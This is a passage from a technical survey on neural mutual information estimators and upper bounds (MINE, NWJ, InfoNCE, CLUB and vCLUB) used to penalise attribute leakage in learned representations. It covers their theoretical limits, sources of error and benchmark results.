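where n is the number of shuffled pairs, drawn independently of the real ones. For NWJ this holds at every n. For MINE it holds only in the limit of large n, because of the logarithm.

With 10 nats of information and 1,000 shuffled pairs, the variance of NWJ is at least 22, so its standard deviation is at least about 4.7 nats. In the example with 22,000 values of T, a shuffled pair matches by chance about once in 22,000 draws, and r is then about 22,000. NWJ gives 11 nats on the roughly 96% of batches that contain no match, and −11 nats on a batch with one match. The estimates average to the correct 10 nats over many batches, but no single batch gives that value. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 nat takes at least 22,000 shuffled pairs, or at least about 485 million if the information is 20 nats.

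In the same example, MINE's estimate can instead rise without limit if a batch contains no match, because the critic can keep lowering its scores on the shuffled pairs. *Combating the Instability of Mutual Information-based Losses via Regularization* (2020) traces unstable training to two behaviours, drifting and exploding critic outputs. Drift is possible because adding a constant to every score leaves DV(g) unchanged. The paper proposes regularised versions of both DV and NWJ to prevent these problems.

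This exponential growth does not occur when T is binary, because e^I is then at most 2. For an attribute with k values, the variance of r over shuffled pairs is at most k − 1, however rare some of the values are. For a binary attribute the variance is at most 1, so a batch of 128 keeps the noise in the shuffled average below 0.09 nats.

But an error that is small in absolute terms can still be as large as the information a penalty leaves behind. With 0.0072 nats left and a batch of 128, the theorem gives a standard deviation of at least 0.0075, which is as large as the remaining information. If that information is spread evenly, so that every guess about T is 56% reliable, the shuffled average has a standard deviation of 0.011. The average of ln r over real pairs has about the same standard deviation, and the two combine to about 0.015, or twice the remaining information.

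| True information (nats) | Batch size | Minimum noise in NWJ (standard deviation) | InfoNCE shortfall with a perfect critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 4.7 | at least 3.1 |
| 0.693 (binary T, fully revealed) | 128 | 0.088 | at most 0.0078 |
| 0.0072 (binary T, 56% accuracy) | 128 | 0.0075 | about 0.0001 |

For small leaks spread evenly over the population, the noise in the whole estimate is about 2/√(nI) times the information I, where n is the number of pairs. Reducing the noise to half of 0.0072 nats takes about 2,200 pairs. Reducing it to half of 0.0008 nats, which corresponds to 52% accuracy, takes about 20,000. A single batch is therefore too small to measure the penalty accurately, but an average over a large held-out set can be precise. The noise does less harm in training than in monitoring because the errors of an unbiased gradient tend to cancel over many steps.

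### What no sample can certify

The variance theorem concerns particular estimators, but McAllester and Stratos proved a limit on certified lower bounds that applies to every method. Their proof relies on the idea that a finite sample will probably miss rare events.

Suppose a method knows P exactly, takes N samples from Q, and returns a number that is at most KL(P‖Q) with probability at least 1 − δ, for any P and Q. Let Q′ be a mixture that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. The density of P is at most N times that of Q′ everywhere, so KL(P‖Q′) is at most ln N. On samples from Q′, the method must therefore return ln N or less with probability at least 1 − δ. With probability at least 1/4, none of the N draws from Q′ comes from P, and in that case the sample has the same distribution as a sample from Q. So on samples from Q, the method returns more than ln N with probability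 at most 4δ, even if the true divergence is 100 nats.

Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, state the same limit for methods that have only samples from both distributions. They conclude that such methods need about e^I samples to certify I nats of mutual information.

The limit of 2 ln N + 5 nats applies to mutual information estimated from N real pairs. The proof relies on mutual information between discrete variables never exceeding the entropy of either one. If no rare value occurs twice in the sample, a method cannot distinguish a distribution with infinitely many rare values from one with only some multiple of N², and in the second case the entropy is at most about 2 ln N plus a constant. A method that is right 99% of the time on every distribution must therefore give an estimate below 2 ln N + 5 at least 96% of the time,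 for any N of 50 or more. With 1,000 pairs, the limit is 18.8 nats.

The result contradicts a theorem in the MINE paper, according to which the number of samples needed for accurate estimates grows only polynomially with M, the largest score the critic can give. McAllester and Stratos found that the proof applies an inequality that depends on the range of the quantity being averaged, but uses the range of g instead of the range of e^g. The required sample size therefore grows exponentially with M. This hardly matters for a binary attribute, because the optimal e^g never has to vary much.

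The theorem rules out one thing, which is a large lower bound that holds with high confidence for every distribution. It does not rule out:

- small lower bounds, including any that a binary attribute could need
- guarantees that rely on assumptions about the distribution
- accurate estimates that come with no guarantee.

Ryu and colleagues point out that plug-in estimators, which learn r and average its logarithm directly, avoid the limit. They avoid it because they aren't guaranteed to be lower bounds, so a high estimate doesn't guarantee that the true mutual information is high. McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator that subtracts one estimated entropy from another, which likewise isn't guaranteed to be a lower or an upper bound.

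The theorem also doesn't cover upper limits, but a simpler argument shows that data alone cannot provide one. Suppose Z takes so many values that none occurs twice in the sample. T could be a fair coin flip independent of Z, or each value of Z could have a fixed label that was originally chosen by coin flip. The labels in the sample are equally random in both cases, but the mutual information is zero in the first and 0.693 nats in the second, where Z determines T completely. No method can tell these cases apart, so none can certify that the mutual information is below 0.693 nats without assuming something about how T depends on Z. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, likewise note that no estimator can be good for all distributions without an assumption of smoothness. In a neural estimator, that assumption comes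 from the critic's architecture and training.

### Error from the critic

Apart from sampling error, the gap between DV(g) and the true mutual information I(Z;T) is KL(P‖G), so it comes entirely from the critic. If the critic gives every pair the same score, G equals Q, the gap equals I(Z;T), and the estimate is zero. An untrained critic with nearly constant scores therefore gives an estimate near zero, however much information Z carries about T.

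A critic's scores can follow the right pattern but have the wrong scale. If the scores are s times ln r and the information is small, DV(g) is about (2s − s²) times the true value. At a tenth of the right scale, the estimate is only 19% of the true value, so a leak of 0.0072 nats appears as 0.0014. At three times the right scale, the estimate for the same leak is about −0.02 nats. As with the confidently wrong adversary, a negative estimate doesn't show that the information has been removed.

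More training cannot help if the critic's architecture cannot express the pattern. Suppose Z is a single number, equal to 0 for everyone in one group and to −1 or 1 with equal probability in the other. Z completely determines the group, so the mutual information is 0.693 nats if the groups are equally large. But Z has the same mean in both groups, so a critic whose scores are linear in z for each value of t cannot give a lower bound above zero.

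Belghazi and colleagues prove that MINE converges to the true information, but only for a suitable choice of network and enough data. Their proof shows that a good critic exists and assumes that the best weights are found. *A Neural Network Algorithm for KL Divergence Estimation with Quantitative Error Bounds* (2025) explains that good network approximations exist if ln r is smooth enough, but that fitting a deep network is a non-convex problem. Gradient ascent can therefore stop at a poor critic, and the critic also has to adapt as the encoder changes.

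A flexible critic can also overfit. Suppose a developer fits a logistic classifier with 64 weights to 1,000 cases in which Z and T are independent, and uses its loss to estimate mutual information. On the cases used for fitting, the estimate is too high by about 64/2,000, or 0.032 nats, on average. On new cases it is too low by about the same amount. A true leak of 0.0072 nats would then appear as roughly 0.039 nats on the fitted data and −0.025 on new data. Only the estimate on new data is still a lower bound, and it may be far too low. Abdelaleem and colleagues note that tests of these estimators often use a fresh batch at every training step, which prevents overfitting and makes the methods look better than they are on a fixed dataset.

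### Which error matters for which attribute

Sampling noise is the main problem when T is a rich vector, such as the lip-movement embedding in *MuteSwap*, and shares many nats with Z. NWJ and MINE become too noisy to use, InfoNCE cannot exceed ln n, and SMILE can overestimate the information. When the true information is far above ln n, the InfoNCE estimate also barely changes as information leaves Z, so a penalty based on it gives the encoder little guidance. Song and Ermon's self-consistency tests on images also showed failures at high information.

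If the encoder does reduce the information, this noise shrinks too. A penalty on a vector can therefore start with an estimate that is mostly noise and end with one that is precise but depends on whether the critic can detect the remaining information. According to Abdelaleem and colleagues, estimation succeeds only if the dependence has a simple low-dimensional structure, the critic is flexible enough to express it, and there is enough data to resolve it. They also warn that there is no accepted test for when neural estimators fail.

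For a binary attribute, critic error is the main concern from the start. A developer can also remove the noise from the shuffled average by using a classifier as the critic. Let q(t|z) be the classifier's predicted probability and set g(z,t) = ln(q(t|z)/p(t)). For every z, the average of e^g over the possible values of T is then exactly 1, so

DV(g) = H(T) − classifier's log loss

which is the bound an adversary gives. The formula no longer contains the logarithm of a batch average, and it needs no moving average, clipping or shuffling. With 56% accuracy and a batch of 128, the noise falls from 0.015 to 0.011 nats, and with 20,000 held-out cases it is about 0.0008. In the example where the groups share the same average, however, a linear classifier would still give zero after any number of cases, with all 0.693 nats in place.

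## Upper-bound estimators: CLUB and its variational form

An upper bound is the right kind of quantity to minimise, because the true information can never exceed it, however hard the information in Z is to detect. But as the coin-flip example showed, samples alone cannot provide such a bound, so the developer has to know something more, usually a probability density. Poole and colleagues point out that in representation learning the developer often knows one, because the encoder adds random noise from a chosen distribution.

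### Bounds for an encoder with known noise

Suppose the encoder computes a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each input, then draws Z from the normal distribution with those values. The developer knows p(z|x) exactly, but not p(z), the distribution of Z over all inputs. I(Z;X) is the average of ln(p(z|x)/p(z)), so an estimator needs a substitute for p(z).

The variational information bottleneck, a method for compressing representations, uses a fixed distribution m(z), called the prior:

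I(Z;X) = E[ln(p(z|x)/m(z))] − KL(p(z)‖m(z)) ≤ E[ln(p(z|x)/m(z))]

The inequality holds for any m because a Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative. With a standard normal prior, each dimension of Z adds (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)/2, averaged over inputs, to the bound. This term takes little computation.

However, the bound also counts any mismatch between Z and the prior. If the encoder maps every input to 5 plus standard normal noise, Z carries no information about the input, yet the bound is 12.5 nats. Training therefore has to move Z towards the prior as well as remove information. *CLEAR* (2025), which separates style from content, rejects the standard normal prior because it gives highly biased estimates. *Hyper-VIB* (2025), a method for sending compressed data between devices, still uses that prior.

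Poole and colleagues avoid choosing a prior by building one from the batch. For each item, their leave-one-out bound replaces p(z) with the average density that the other n − 1 items give to the same z:

I(Z;X) ≤ E[ average over i of ln( p(zᵢ|xᵢ) / ( (1/(n−1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ p(zᵢ|xⱼ) ) ) ]

If the average in the denominator also includes item i, the formula becomes InfoNCE with its best critic, which is a lower bound. The developer therefore gets both an upper and a lower bound on the mutual information without training a second network.

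The leave-one-out bound needs about n² density calculations for a batch of n items, and Poole and colleagues found large bias and variance when the batch is too small. It can also be unstable. An item whose mean is ten standard deviations from its nearest neighbour's contributes more than 50 nats on average by itself. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020) tested the bound in *CLUB*, training with it failed on a handwritten-digit task.

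Both bounds limit I(Z;X), the information that the representation Z carries about the whole input X. I(Z;T) can't exceed I(Z;X), by the data processing inequality, but this doesn't usefully constrain I(Z;T) when the attribute T is binary and balanced. If Z determines a balanced binary task label, it must carry at least 0.693 nats about X, and it can't carry more than 0.693 nats about T anyway.

The bounds are more useful for separating two parts of a representation, Z₁ and Z₂. If the encoder adds independent noise to each part, then

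I(Z₁;Z₂) = I(Z₁;X) + I(Z₂;X) − I(Z₁,Z₂;X)

Bounding each of the first two terms from above and the third from below gives an upper bound on the information the parts share. Poole and colleagues applied the many-part version to images of simple shapes. Their model learned separate features for position and scale, but not for rotation.

### CLUB with the true conditional

CLUB, short for contrastive log-ratio upper bound, applies directly to I(Z;T) and doesn't need a prior. It needs one conditional distribution, here p(t|z), and compares its logarithm on real pairs P and shuffled pairs Q:

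CLUB = E_P[ln p(t|z)] − E_Q[ln p(t|z)]

The true information is E_P[ln p(t|z)] − E[ln p(t)]. The first term is the same in both, so

CLUB − I(Z;T) = E[ln p(t)] − E_Q[ln p(t|z)]

For each value t, p(t) is the average of p(t|z) over z. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the gap is never negative. It is zero only if p(t|z) is the same for every z, which means Z and T are independent.

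The gap also equals KL(Q‖P), so CLUB is KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P). When Z and T are nearly independent, the two divergences are almost equal, so CLUB is about twice the true mutual information.

A Gaussian example shows how loose the bound can become. Let Z and T be standard normal with correlation ρ. Given z, T is normal with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². The average squared distance between t and ρz is 1 − ρ² for real pairs and 1 + ρ² for shuffled pairs. Dividing the difference by twice the variance gives

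CLUB = ρ²/(1 − ρ²), while I(Z;T) = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.9, CLUB is 4.26 nats and the truth is 0.83. Near zero, CLUB is about ρ² and the truth about ρ²/2.

For small leaks about a balanced binary attribute, the factor of two does no harm. If every guess about T is 56% reliable, CLUB is 0.0145 nats and the truth is 0.0072. Applying Pinsker's inequality to both of CLUB's divergences gives

attacker's accuracy ≤ 1/2 + √CLUB/2

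which is 56.0% here, the attacker's actual accuracy.

CLUB is infinite if Z reveals a binary T with certainty for even 1% of people. Shuffling pairs some of those people with the wrong value of T, which has probability zero given their z. An exact CLUB penalty would therefore heavily penalize fully exposing even a few people, although their exposure adds little to the mutual information.

### What the learned version guarantees

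A developer who knew p(t|z) could compute I(Z;T) without any of this. In practice a network q(t|z) has to learn it from samples, and the result is vCLUB, the variational form:

vCLUB = E_P[ln q(t|z)] − E_Q[ln q(t|z)]

Cheng and colleagues write that vCLUB "no longer guarantees a upper bound". Their Theorem 3.2 gives a condition under which it remains one. Let G(z,t) = p(z)q(t|z) be the distribution of pairs that q implies. Subtracting the true information from vCLUB leaves

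vCLUB − I(Z;T) = KL(Q‖G) − KL(P‖G)

so vCLUB is an upper bound exactly when G is at least as close to the real pairs as to the shuffled ones. Maximising q's likelihood brings G closer to the real pairs, which is why training fits q this way.

If q ignores Z, its score depends only on T. T has the same distribution in real and shuffled pairs, so vCLUB is exactly zero, however much information Z carries about T. In the earlier example where both groups have the same average, a logistic regression ends up ignoring Z, so vCLUB misses all of the information.

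Corollary 3.3 covers the case where the condition fails. If the average divergence of q from the true conditional is at most ε, vCLUB is then within ε of the truth. Together the two results give

I(Z;T) ≤ vCLUB + ε

This looks like a usable guarantee, but the developer can't measure ε. It is q's expected log loss minus H(T|Z), and anyone who knew H(T|Z) would already know the mutual information. The actual value of ε is KL(P‖G), which is also the gap between the truth and the lower bound that q gives as an adversary. It follows that

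vCLUB = (H(T) − q's log loss) + KL(Q‖G)

With this value of ε, the guarantee ensures only that vCLUB is at least as large as the lower bound from the same network. Calling vCLUB an upper bound doesn't help detect information that q fails to capture.

Cheng and colleagues argue that ε will be small because large networks with enough data can closely approximate the true conditional. Their proof covers only a Gaussian conditional with a known variance, and its last step fails because it requires an error to shrink to zero. That error includes the random noise in the predicted variable, which remains even when the network is perfect.

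### How well q has to fit

For small leaks, CLUB is about twice the true information, so vCLUB can remain an upper bound even when q is somewhat wrong. If q's scores, ln(q(t|z)/p(t)), are s times their correct values, vCLUB is about 2s times the true information and stays an upper bound as long as s is at least one half. At s = 0.1, it is barely higher than the lower bound. If q models the dependence on one part of Z perfectly and ignores the rest, that part must carry at least about half of the leaked information for the upper bound to hold.

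The Gaussian example shows the effect of a wrong variance. If q predicts a normal distribution with mean bz and variance v, then

vCLUB = bρ/v

With b = ρ and v = 1 − ρ², this is CLUB. If b is zero, the estimate is zero, and if b has the wrong sign, the estimate is negative. A variance that is too small can make the estimate arbitrarily large. The last column of the table is for a q that has the correct mean but a variance fixed at 1.

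| Correlation ρ | True information (nats) | CLUB | vCLUB, variance fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.0101 | 0.0100 |
| 0.5 | 0.144 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.830 | 4.26 | 0.810 |
| 0.99 | 1.96 | 49.3 | 0.980 |

With the variance fixed, vCLUB falls below the true mutual information once the correlation exceeds about 0.89. The values in the last column are also closer to the true value than CLUB's are, so a badly fitted q can make vCLUB look like a better estimator.

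Something like this probably happened in the simulations by Cheng and colleagues, which used 20 pairs of correlated Gaussian variables with up to 10 nats of mutual information in total. At 10 nats, the exact value of CLUB is 34.4 nats, which is 24.4 too high. Yet they report that vCLUB had the lowest bias of the estimators they plotted, including InfoNCE, whose error there cannot be much more than 10 nats. The learned q must therefore have given a value far below CLUB's.

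The fixed-prior and leave-one-out bounds also lose their guarantee if a learned q replaces the known density. Cheng and colleagues show that the fixed-prior version remains an upper bound only when q's error is no larger than the mismatch between the prior and the real distribution. A worse prior therefore makes the bound more likely to hold, but also looser.

### The training algorithm

The conditional p(t|z) changes whenever the encoder does, so Cheng and colleagues alternate between the two networks. Each iteration has three steps:

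1. Encode a batch of n inputs and update q to raise the average of ln q(tᵢ|zᵢ).
2. Compute vCLUB on the batch, comparing each zᵢ's score on its own tᵢ with its average score on all n values of t.
3. Hold q fixed and update the encoder to lower vCLUB together with the task loss.

The second step needs n² scores. A sampled variant compares each zᵢ with one random t from the batch, so it needs only about 2n scores. Sampling adds noise but doesn't change the expected value, because vCLUB averages logarithms, unlike MINE and the leave-one-out bound, which take the logarithm of an average.

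Both estimates are slightly too low on average, although Cheng and colleagues call them unbiased. The comparison values include each item's own t, which multiplies the expected estimate by 1 − 1/n, a reduction of 1.6% with a batch of 64. Leaving out the item's own t corrects this.

For a binary attribute, no sampling is needed, because a classifier gives the probability of both values at once. If a fraction π of people have T = 1, vCLUB simplifies to

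vCLUB = π(1 − π) × (q's average log-odds for T = 1 in group 1 − its average in group 0)

The encoder can therefore bring the penalty to zero for the current q by making two averages equal, even if the two distributions otherwise differ completely. Only a refitted q can then detect the difference. Li and colleagues train this kind of penalty for reward models. Predicting an answer's exact length was too hard for q, so they reduced length to a binary attribute, whether the preferred answer is the longer one, and used a two-layer classifier as q.

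### How later papers describe the guarantee

Several papers repeat the warning that vCLUB may not be an upper bound, then rely on a good fit. *LEGO* (2025), which removes users' private attributes from recommender systems, gives the condition from Theorem 3.2 but still describes the training step as estimating an upper bound. *TOIB* (2026), on distributed communication, calls vCLUB reliable in practice as long as q approximates the conditional well enough. *Disentangled Speaker Representation Learning via Mutual Information Minimization* (Mun, Han and colleagues, 2022) also states the caveat, but calls its three vCLUB terms upper bounds when separating a speaker's voice from the recording device.

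Li and colleagues omit the caveat and claim that the bound holds for any q, but they prove it only for the true conditional and then substitute q without justification. Their printed training loss also has the wrong sign, so minimising it would increase the estimated information.

*Quantifying Dimensional Independence in Speech* (2026) uses MINE and CLUB together to bound the information from several directions, and clamps q's variance. Clamping can stop the estimate from exploding, but a minimum variance that is too high can push the estimate below the true value, as in the table. Agreement between the two estimators is weak evidence, because both values are close to zero if neither network can detect the dependence.

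Su, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Factor Disentanglement for Recommendation in Various Context Scenarios*, modify vCLUB to help separate two representations, one of a user's stable preferences and one of the influence of circumstances such as the weather. They argue that with a single q that predicts the second from the first, the encoder can lower the penalty by removing information from the first representation and spreading out the second. They therefore train a network in each direction and average the two estimates. On data about app use and restaurant visits, this gave better and more consistent recommendations than the one-way version.

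The problem Su and colleagues describe comes from the learned q. Exact CLUB has the same value in both directions because KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P) is symmetric in Z and T. They call it "obvious" that their average is still an upper bound, but neither of the two estimates in it is guaranteed to be one. They also fit both networks by mean squared error, which amounts to fixing the variance.

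## Measured accuracy where the true value is known

The formulas show which way each estimator tends to err, but not how large its errors are on a given kind of data. To measure the errors, researchers run the estimators on data whose mutual information they already know.

### How to build data with a known answer

Tests usually start with correlated Gaussians. Two jointly Gaussian variables with correlation ρ have −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats of mutual information, and the information in independent pairs adds up, so a tester can set any total by choosing ρ and the number of pairs. Gaussians are also an easy case, because the covariance matrix describes their dependence completely.

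A tester can make the problem harder without changing the true mutual information by passing each variable through its own one-to-one map. Abdelaleem and colleagues cube one of the variables, or send both through fixed random networks that turn ten dimensions into 500. However, the true value is only sure to stay the same if the map really is one-to-one. When they used random networks on low-dimensional data, every estimate was too low. They attributed this to the networks flattening parts of the data, which would have destroyed some of the information.

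*A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (Lee and Rhee, 2024) uses real images and text, whose distributions have no known formula. The tester draws a class at random and then picks two images from that class. If the class is always recognisable and the images have nothing else in common, their mutual information is exactly the entropy of the class. For ten equally common digits, this is ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

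For smaller values, the tester adds a binary symmetric channel, which flips a two-valued class with probability e before choosing the second image. If the classes are equally common, the mutual information between the images is ln 2 − h(e) nats, where h is the binary entropy, as in the bound for an attacker with error rate e. A flip rate of 10% gives 0.368 nats, and a flip rate of 44% gives 0.0072. Ten independent sources used together can carry up to 10 bits, or 6.93 nats.

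### Errors by true value

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compares seven estimators on synthetic and image data. In one synthetic test, a standard normal variable is rounded to one of k roughly equally likely levels, so the mutual information between the variable and its rounded value is about ln k nats. The table gives the error in nats with 10,000 samples, averaged over ten runs.

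| Estimator | True value 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 2.25 | 4.07 |
| NWJ | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 2.78 | 4.70 |
| InfoNCE | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 2.02 | 3.93 |
| KSG (nearest neighbours) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 6.12 |
| WKL (nearest neighbours) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 8.00 | 10.00 |
| MINDE-C (diffusion model) | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 2.95 | 4.96 |

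MINE's estimates are off by 3% when the true value is 1 nat and by 41% when it is 10 nats. At 10 nats there are about 22,000 levels but only 10,000 samples, so more than half of the levels never appear in the data. InfoNCE is also limited by its batch size, because its estimates cannot exceed the natural logarithm of that size. In the same benchmark, with a batch size of 512, they level off at 6.24 nats, so they are at least 3.76 nats too low when the true value is 10 nats.

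The WKL row matters most for anyone who wants to remove information. Its error equals the true value every time, so WKL must have returned zero whatever the data contained. When the variables are independent, the true value is zero and WKL's estimate is exactly right. Accuracy on independent data therefore cannot distinguish a good estimator from one that always returns zero.

More data doesn't necessarily make estimates more accurate when the true mutual information is high. On four-dimensional Gaussians that share 8 nats, MINE gave 6.71 nats with 1,000 samples and 6.66 with 100,000. MINDE-C, which compares diffusion models of one variable fitted with and without the other variable as input, improved with more data and reached 7.81 nats with 100,000 samples. But its estimates can be far too high with little data. It gave 28.9 nats with 1,000 samples and 360 with 100.

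Only the left side of the table is relevant for a binary attribute, and it makes estimation look easier than it is. Foresti and colleagues also trained invertible networks to bend Gaussian data into other shapes. At a true value of 1 nat, MINE and InfoNCE were both off by 0.02 on the original Gaussians. When the data lay along an S-shaped sheet with the same mutual information, MINE was off by 0.27 and InfoNCE by 0.56.

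The form of the data mattered just as much with images. When the critic received pairs of handwritten MNIST digits as raw pixels, MINE's error was 0.24 nats, almost half of the true value of 0.5. The estimators failed completely on raw pixels from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. When a separately trained network first reduced each photograph to 16 numbers, MINE's error at a true value of 0.5 nats was 0.01, and with 512 numbers it was 0.05.

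These errors depend on how easily the critic can infer the class from its input, which is easy when a network has already extracted useful features. A penalty trains the encoder to make the class harder to infer, so the errors on raw pixels may be a better guide to training than the errors on good features.

No estimator was best on every test. KSG, which needs no training and works from the distances between neighbouring samples, was at least as accurate as the neural methods on the 16-number photographs, with errors of 0.01 or less. With 512 numbers, it was too slow to finish. For a small representation, it can be used to check a trained critic with little computation.

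### InfoNCE-anchor

Ryu and colleagues used Lee and Rhee's suite to test a correction to InfoNCE. Adding the same constant to every score for a given z doesn't change which candidate scores highest as its partner, so the critic learns ln r only up to an unknown constant for each z. Its scores therefore cannot go directly into the definition of mutual information.

Their version, InfoNCE-anchor, adds one more possible answer, which is that none of the K candidates is the partner. If rᵢ is the critic's estimate of the density ratio for candidate i, the classifier assigns

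- probability rᵢ / (ν + Σⱼ rⱼ) to candidate i
- probability ν / (ν + Σⱼ rⱼ) to "none of them"

where ν is a fixed positive number. Since ν doesn't change with the scores, a critic with the wrong scale now gives wrong probabilities, and training corrects it. The estimate is the average of ln r over real pairs. It has no ceiling at the logarithm of the batch size, but it is also no longer a lower bound.

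The test covered Gaussians, MNIST digits and film reviews converted to vectors by the language model BERT. The true values were 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits, with 20 runs at each setting. The main results are for batches of 64, although the paper's appendix gives a batch size of 16 for the Gaussian data. InfoNCE cannot estimate more than 6 bits with a batch of 64, so it could not have been right at 8 or 10. InfoNCE-anchor's estimates were closest to the true values on all three kinds of data. A version with a single candidate, which amounts to an ordinary classifier that separates real pairs from shuffled ones, did about as well on the Gaussians but worse on the digits and reviews.

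This can help a penalty on a vector more than a penalty on a binary attribute, because a classifier used as the critic for a binary attribute already has the right scale.

Better estimates also didn't improve training. When Ryu and colleagues used the objectives to train an image network, a linear classifier on its features reached 65.7% accuracy with the anchor and 66.0% without it. They maximised the objective in that experiment, whereas a penalty minimises the estimate, which none of their experiments did.

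### An estimator trained on examples

*MIST* (Gritsai, Richards and colleagues, 2025) replaces the critic with a network trained to predict mutual information from a whole dataset at once. The training data consisted of 625,000 synthetic datasets, each with 10 to 500 samples and a known mutual information between 0 and 40 nats. A second version predicts quantiles, which give an interval around the estimate.

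With 300 to 500 samples, the quantile version had a median squared error of 0.0069 on the types of distribution it had trained on, compared with 0.049 for KSG and 1.4 for MINE. The typical errors were therefore about 0.08, 0.22 and 1.2 nats. On types it had not trained on, its typical error rose to about 0.35 nats, well below KSG's 1.7 and MINE's 4.6. These figures are averages over a wide range of true values, so they aren't directly comparable with the table above.

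MIST would be practical as a penalty because it is fast and doesn't need refitting as the encoder changes. It takes about half a millisecond per dataset, compared with 2.75 seconds to fit MINE. It also worked as a training signal. When Gritsai and colleagues learned feature weights by increasing the estimated mutual information, MIST identified the two informative features out of 32 more reliably than KSG or MINE did.

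However, it isn't ready for this purpose. All the training data were continuous, and Gritsai and colleagues warn that discrete distributions, which include any binary attribute, may cause trouble. They also recommend first reducing the data to fewer than 32 dimensions. The upper ends of the intervals, which someone checking for leaks would rely on, failed 4.3% of the time on familiar types of distribution and 27.5% on unfamiliar ones. An encoder in training keeps producing new distributions, which may not stay close to the familiar ones. Gritsai and colleagues describe the reliability of all such estimators during optimisation as an open problem.

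### Tests that need no true value

Developers don't know the true value for their own data, so Song and Ermon proposed three tests based on properties that mutual information always has. They used images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared each image with a copy that showed only its top rows.

- **Independence:** the estimate should be zero when the two variables are independent, here when no rows are visible.
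- **Data processing:** adding a second copy of the image with even fewer rows visible should leave the estimate unchanged, because the extra rows are already there.
- **Additivity:** the estimate for two unrelated images together should be twice the estimate for one.

They compared three critic-based estimators with a generative one, which uses variational autoencoders to model the distributions directly. Gritsai and colleagues later ran the tests on MIST.

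| Estimator | Independence | Data processing | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | passed | passed | failed |
| SMILE | passed | passed | failed |
| MINE | passed | failed on MNIST | failed |
| Generative model | failed | failed on CIFAR-10 | passed |
| MIST | roughly passed | failed | failed |

The critic-based estimators passed the additivity test only when very few image rows were visible. The estimate for two images should have been twice the estimate for one, but with more rows visible the ratio fell towards 1, so the second image added almost nothing. A penalty with this fault would barely fall if an encoder removed one of two leaks.

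To run the tests on a representation Z and an attribute T, a developer can freeze the encoder and refit the critic each time:

1. Shuffle T among the cases and estimate again, about 20 times. The spread of the results shows what the estimator returns when there is nothing to find.
2. Append to Z some function of itself, such as the output of a random layer. The estimate should stay the same. Then add noise to Z, which should never raise it.
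3. Join the cases in random pairs, so that each new case has two representations and two attribute values. The estimate should double. Joining halves the number of cases, so the fair comparison is with an estimate from half of the original data.

An estimator that always returns zero passes all three tests, since processing leaves zero unchanged and doubling it still gives zero. Estimates are also close to zero after successful penalty training, so the developer needs another test to check whether the estimator misses information. One option is to plant a leak with a binary symmetric channel, by appending to Z a coordinate that matches a balanced T 56% of the time. If Z otherwise carries almost no information about T, the estimate should rise by about 0.0072 nats. Detecting a change this small takes a few thousand held-out cases. A critic that misses the planted leak is unsuitable for use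 in a penalty. Finding the leak is only an easy test, because a single separate coordinate is much simpler to read than the information an encoder retains when trained against a critic.

### A protocol with error bars

Most neural estimators return a single number with no indication of how far to trust it. Abdelaleem and colleagues propose a procedure that gives an error bar and can also report that no reliable estimate is possible:

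1. Split the data into γ equal parts, for every γ from 1 to 10, and estimate the information separately in each part.
2. For each estimate, train the critic while tracking its value on held-out data. Find the epoch at which the held-out value peaks, and record the value on the training data at that epoch.
3. Repeat with more dimensions in the critic's internal embeddings until the estimate stops rising.
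4. Plot the average estimate against γ. If the points lie on a straight line, extend it to γ = 0, which corresponds to unlimited data, and use the scatter between parts to calculate the error bar.
5. If the points do not lie on a straight line, report that the estimation failed.

On seven standard test problems with true values between 0.18 and 1.62 nats, the procedure's estimates were all within one error bar of the true value, while plain InfoNCE estimates were 0.08 to 0.32 nats too low. On pairs of distorted digits that share only their class, the procedure gave 2.17 ± 0.08 nats with 16,384 pairs, against a true value of 2.30. On a synthetic problem with 500 dimensions on each side, it came close to the true value of 2.77 nats with only 256 samples.

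That last result relied on the dependence having only ten underlying dimensions. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 2.77 nats over 100 or 500 dimensions, InfoNCE underestimated the total even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 dimensions, each carried only 0.0055 nats. An encoder that leaves many faint traces of an attribute instead of one clear trace would cause the same problem.

The straight-line check detects errors that shrink as the dataset grows, but not errors from using the wrong kind of critic. In the earlier example, where two groups have the same average but different distributions, a linear classifier gives an estimate close to zero at every subset size. The points lie on a flat line, so the result is zero with a small error bar, even though the group can be determined completely from Z. Abdelaleem and colleagues tell users to choose an architecture that suits the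 data, which for a learned representation means trying several.

The reported number is also not a lower bound, because it comes from the training data. Someone who wants to prove that a leak exists should use the held-out value. The procedure trains 55 critics for each embedding size, so it is practical for checking a frozen encoder but not for calculating a penalty at every training step.

### What the benchmarks leave untested

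Limiting attackers to 55% accuracy on a balanced attribute requires the true mutual information to be below 0.005 nats, and few benchmark cases come near that. The smallest value in the comparison by Ryu and colleagues is 2 bits (1.39 nats), twice the maximum for a binary attribute. The smallest non-zero value is 0.5 nats in the work of Foresti and colleagues and 0.18 nats in the seven test problems of Abdelaleem and colleagues.

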